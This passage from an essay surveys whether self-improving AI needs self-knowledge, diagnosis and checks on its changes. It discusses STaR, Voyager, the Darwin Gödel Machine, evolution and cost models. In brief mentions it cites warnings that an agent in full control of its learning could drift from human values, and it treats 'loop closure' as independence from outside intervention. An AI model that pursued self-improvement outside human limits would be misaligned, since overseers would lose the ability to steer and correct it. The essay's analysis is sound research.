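*Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) makes the fullest argument for necessity. They argue that an agent has to know its own abilities, the demands of its tasks and the learning methods open to it. The agent uses this knowledge to plan what to learn and how, and it evaluates its progress so that it can revise the plan. These components overlap with the three capabilities, but the self-knowledge they require is about abilities, so an agent could have it without any description of its own code.

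In most existing systems, people design the procedure that does these jobs, and it stays the same while the agent changes. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition, and call it intrinsic when the agent makes the decisions.

One of their examples is STaR, a method for teaching a language model to reason. The model attempts problems with known answers, and the procedure trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model fails, it can get the answer as a hint and write reasoning that leads to it. The model improves without ever assessing its abilities or considering another way to learn. But a loop built around known answers is little use for teaching a robot fine motor skills, so people have to design another one for tasks like that.

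A fixed self-improvement loop can also become less effective as the agent improves. Liu and van der Schaar cite evidence that this happens when a model's ability to produce answers outpaces its ability to judge them.

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, does more of the work itself. It writes skills as short programs, keeps track of what it can do and chooses its next task accordingly. It outperformed versions that took outside guidance, including one that followed an expert's curriculum, although its method of acquiring skills never changed. Liu and van der Schaar see such cases as signs that agents keep improving for longer when they have more control over their learning, but they admit only systematic studies could confirm this.

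A fixed loop can keep working as long as its assumptions stay true while the system changes. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, has followed much the same rule as networks grew from thousands of weights to hundreds of billions. It assumes that small changes to the weights have small effects on the error, which is much less restrictive than STaR's assumption that problems have known answers.

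### A scale of autonomy and a formal conjecture

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions, places AI systems on a five-level scale. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the lowest level follows improvement procedures designed by engineers, and then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it identifies what new information or experience it needs and adapts after deployment. At the highest level, it keeps refining the methods of improvement. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that systems get better at identifying their own weaknesses as they move up the scale.

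The scale describes how much of the work the AI does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* treats this as separate from how strong the evidence is that a system improves. A system at the lowest level with good engineers might improve faster than one at the highest. A system therefore needs self-diagnosis to rank high on the scale, but it might improve without it.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it contains a description of itself and can simulate what that description would do. The conjecture is about a formal model, and they add that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee better performance.

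They also state a theorem that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must have a working body and a description that can generate that body. This is roughly what the definition suggests, since a program can hardly make a deliberate change to a part it has no description of. The theorem doesn't cover programs that rewrite only some of their parts or that change at random.

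### Improvement without understanding

The mathematician John von Neumann inspired the conjecture, but his example can also support the opposite conclusion. In the late 1940s he worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. A copier duplicates a tape that holds the machine's blueprint, but doesn't interpret it. A constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and a controller attaches the other copy to the new machine.

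Suppose the machine also has a part that does some other job, and random damage alters the blueprint. Damage to the instructions for the copying machinery can leave offspring unable to reproduce, but later generations inherit changes to the instructions for the extra part. Variants that reproduce more successfully become more common, so more capable machines can appear even if none of them reasons about its blueprint.

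Biological evolution works similarly. Editing a genome can change the organism, but what happens to the body during life mostly doesn't change the genome's sequence. In Maes's terms, the causal connection runs in only one direction. The organism also doesn't read its genome to find out what is wrong with it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts genetic evolution as a form of recursive improvement, with code taking the place of genes in AI. There, "self" means only that the process feeds back on itself.

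Evolutionary program search applies variation and selection to code. The simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that selection can account for the machine's rise in score even if the edits do nothing on average. The machine's real edits were very different from random mutations, though, because a language model that knew a lot about programming wrote them. The model could propose tools that help coding agents in general without diagnosing what was wrong with this particular agent.

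AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it too had no description of its own parts to reason about. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that AlphaZero improved within a fixed framework that people had designed. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned from game results that the rules determined exactly.

Gradient descent is a less clear-cut counterexample. The network has no model of itself, but the training software has an exact map of which numbers feed into which. It works backwards through this map to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, which is a kind of diagnosis. Without the map, the software could nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network, but for Llama 3.1 70B that would take about 70 billion runs per update. Working backwards takes about as much computation as a few runs. So a network can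 improve without a model of itself, but at this size it depends on the training software for diagnosis.

### What diagnosis is worth

Suppose 1 in 200 random changes to the invoice agent helps, and diagnosis raises this to 1 in 20. An improver then needs an average of 20 trials, instead of 200, to find a helpful change. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it needs 59 trials instead of 598.

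Let *c* be the cost of a trial and *d* the cost of diagnosis for each proposal. Let *p* be the chance that a random change helps and *q* the chance that a diagnosed one does. The average cost of a helpful change is *c*/*p* without diagnosis and (*c* + *d*)/*q* with it. The two are equal when

*d* = *c*(*q*/*p* − 1)

Here *q*/*p* is 10, so the advantage disappears when diagnosis costs nine times as much as a trial. If a trial costs $10, that limit is $90 per proposal, or $1,800 for a single diagnosis that can guide all 20 proposals.

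Building the diagnostic tool also costs money. If using it costs $10 per proposal, the cost of a helpful change falls from $2,000 to $400, so a tool that cost $16,000 to build pays for itself after ten helpful changes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly evaluates a new adaptation method by the effectiveness and cost of its later updates.

Real ratios may be much lower than ten. When edits were confined to the shop agent's faulty function, He's improver repaired the target failure 3.3 times as often after seeing that failure as after seeing an unrelated one. At that ratio, finding the relevant failure would save at most 2.3 trials per proposal. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits repaired their targets no more often than other failures, so aiming at a particular failure had no measured benefit to offset the effort of finding it.

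Diagnosis can also make test results more trustworthy. Suppose a test accepts 80 per cent of helpful changes and 5 per cent of useless ones. If one of 200 random changes helps, the test accepts an average of 0.8 helpful changes and about 10 useless ones, so only 7 per cent of the accepted changes are real improvements. If 10 of 200 diagnosed changes help, it accepts an average of 8 helpful changes and 9.5 useless ones, so 46 per cent are real improvements. An improver that guesses therefore needs stricter tests, which use more resources.

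The advantage grows if an improvement requires several changes at once. If it requires two, and the improver has an independent 1 in 200 chance of finding each, random search takes 40,000 trials on average. If each chance is 1 in 20, it takes 400. With three changes, the averages are 8 million and 8,000. This is the best reason to expect blind search to fail as systems become more complicated.

The argument is much weaker if each change helps by itself, because a loop can find one, keep it and then look for the next. Finding two changes one at a time would take about 400 random trials instead of 40,000. For example, repairing both retrieval and reading would correct 34 of the invoice agent's answers, but repairing retrieval alone would correct 6, enough for a large test to detect. How often valuable improvements can be broken into steps that each help is an open question, and the answer probably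 varies between systems.

Even a self-improvement loop that analyzes its failures may not outperform simpler uses of the same budget. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic harness evolution did not consistently beat using more computation on each task, given the same budget.

### Where does the system end?

Whether a system lacks a capability depends on what we count as part of the system. For example, AlphaEvolve doesn't find its own bottlenecks unless we include the engineers who choose its targets.

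Because people build every agent, Liu and van der Schaar draw the boundary by who makes the decisions while the agent learns, not by who wrote its first instructions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats independence as a matter of degree, called loop closure, which is how far a system generates its own tasks, obtains feedback, and chooses and adopts changes without outside intervention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows an improving system to include people, automated evaluators and computers as well as AI agents, but requires a statement of where and how much people are involved.

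The boundary may also vary by task. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and quotes the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, which describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. A compiler, for instance, can replace human judgment about whether code runs, but not about whether the program is worth writing.

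If the boundary is narrow, today's models still lack some of what they need. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statements that AI at least collaborates in over 90 per cent of the company's AI research and development, but that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part it measured. Chen, Wang and Qu describe an essay in which Anthropic judges current systems to be far along in carrying out research but held back in choosing which problems matter. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and called verification "the real gap" (*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, 2026).

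AI agents seem to have trouble changing their approach without human guidance. Salvaggio describes a small experiment, with two case studies, in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and didn't start again when an approach had clearly failed. The newsletter Turing Post reports a similar pattern from a study of agents that train other models. Those agents can try a different approach when a person suggests one, but otherwise keep to their original plan.

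If the system includes the people who designed the training, AlphaZero and gradient descent are no longer counterexamples to the claim that self-improvement needs all three capabilities. Defining the system this broadly makes the claim easier to defend but less interesting, since most engineering teams can describe their system, diagnose its faults and test their repairs. Evolution is still a counterexample, because even a system that included all life before humans would contain nobody who understood a genome or worked out which part to change.

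Evolution doesn't improve anything on purpose, so a defender of the claim can exclude it as a counterexample, but only by limiting the claim to deliberate improvement. Yudkowsky's requirements for a seed AI also applied to a particular design, not to every process that can produce intelligence.

### Taking one capability away

No experiment removes self-representation completely, but Yu and colleagues removed part of it. Their improver could still read the harness code but did not inherit the memory of past edits. In a single comparison, it gained about 70 per cent less on workplace tasks than it did with that memory.

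*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends a similar comparison called a frozen-knowledge control. The evaluator keeps the improver but withholds the repair knowledge it has acquired, and any drop in performance measures what that knowledge contributed. The test would not show whether the knowledge has to be in the system, because a person could have supplied it.

Lu's small programs give the clearest result for diagnosis. When the agent ignored earlier failures, it could still reach the same range of targets, but its search was about 100 times as long. With a limit of 100 calls to the checker, it would have reached only about 5 per cent of the targets, so inefficiency can make a system incapable in practice. After deployment, losing the ability to detect failures can prevent improvement altogether, as with Codex's programs, because nobody calls a repairer who could have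 fixed the problem.

Removing the check on whether changes help seems to hurt self-improvement the most. The Darwin Gödel Machine barely improved when every working child agent replaced its parent, whether or not it performed better. That version also had no archive of earlier agents, so the missing check may not fully explain the result.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review evidence that when a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds, and its reasoning often gets worse without outside feedback. Training successive models on earlier models' outputs can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and quality that spreads through later generations. They note that even a system with a perfect model of itself could suffer this, because the damage is in the data.

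The check doesn't have to be strict, and it can come from outside the system. Sun and colleagues found that keeping whatever scored best worked about as well as their much stricter rule. STaR checks against answers that people supplied, and in evolution the environment determines which variants survive and reproduce. But the check's results must correlate at least weakly with real improvement, or the changes it keeps will be no better than a random selection.

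### Necessary for what?

If the capabilities are necessary for lasting improvement, a loop without them should stop improving however large its budget. Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fall short as tasks and abilities change, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture a limit for recursive self-modification in their formal model. The plateaus they cite don't settle whether the capabilities are necessary, because many come from loops with poor feedback. Better feedback might restart progress in those loops without giving the system any more knowledge of itself.

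If self-representation and diagnosis are necessary only for efficiency, the loop should still improve without them but use more resources. Evolution is the main precedent. Schlak reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, takes inspiration from the way evolution builds each innovation on earlier ones. But if useful changes have to occur together, the resources needed could grow so quickly that the loop would fail to improve on any realistic budget, just as it would if both capabilities were strictly necessary.

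If an AI needs these capabilities only to improve autonomously, it should keep improving while people or outside tools supply them and falter when that help ends. AlphaEvolve's success with targets that people chose fits this view, as does the tendency of research agents to stick with a failing plan. Liu and van der Schaar also see a role for outside help, warning that an agent in full control of its learning might get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift away from human values. In one arrangement they suggest, people set the goals and limits and the agent manages its learning within them, gaining more control as it proves trustworthy.

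Researchers could separate these explanations by running self-improvement loops with and without self-knowledge at several budgets, and repeating each run with and without human diagnosis. All the loops would need the same reliable check, or researchers could mistake a difference in verification for a difference in self-knowledge.

A system might also start without all three capabilities and acquire them as it improves. Liu and van der Schaar suggest evolutionary selection as one way to develop metacognition, by running many versions of an agent and keeping those that improve themselves most effectively. This blind search could produce a system that no longer depends on it, much as biological evolution produced people who can study their own genomes.
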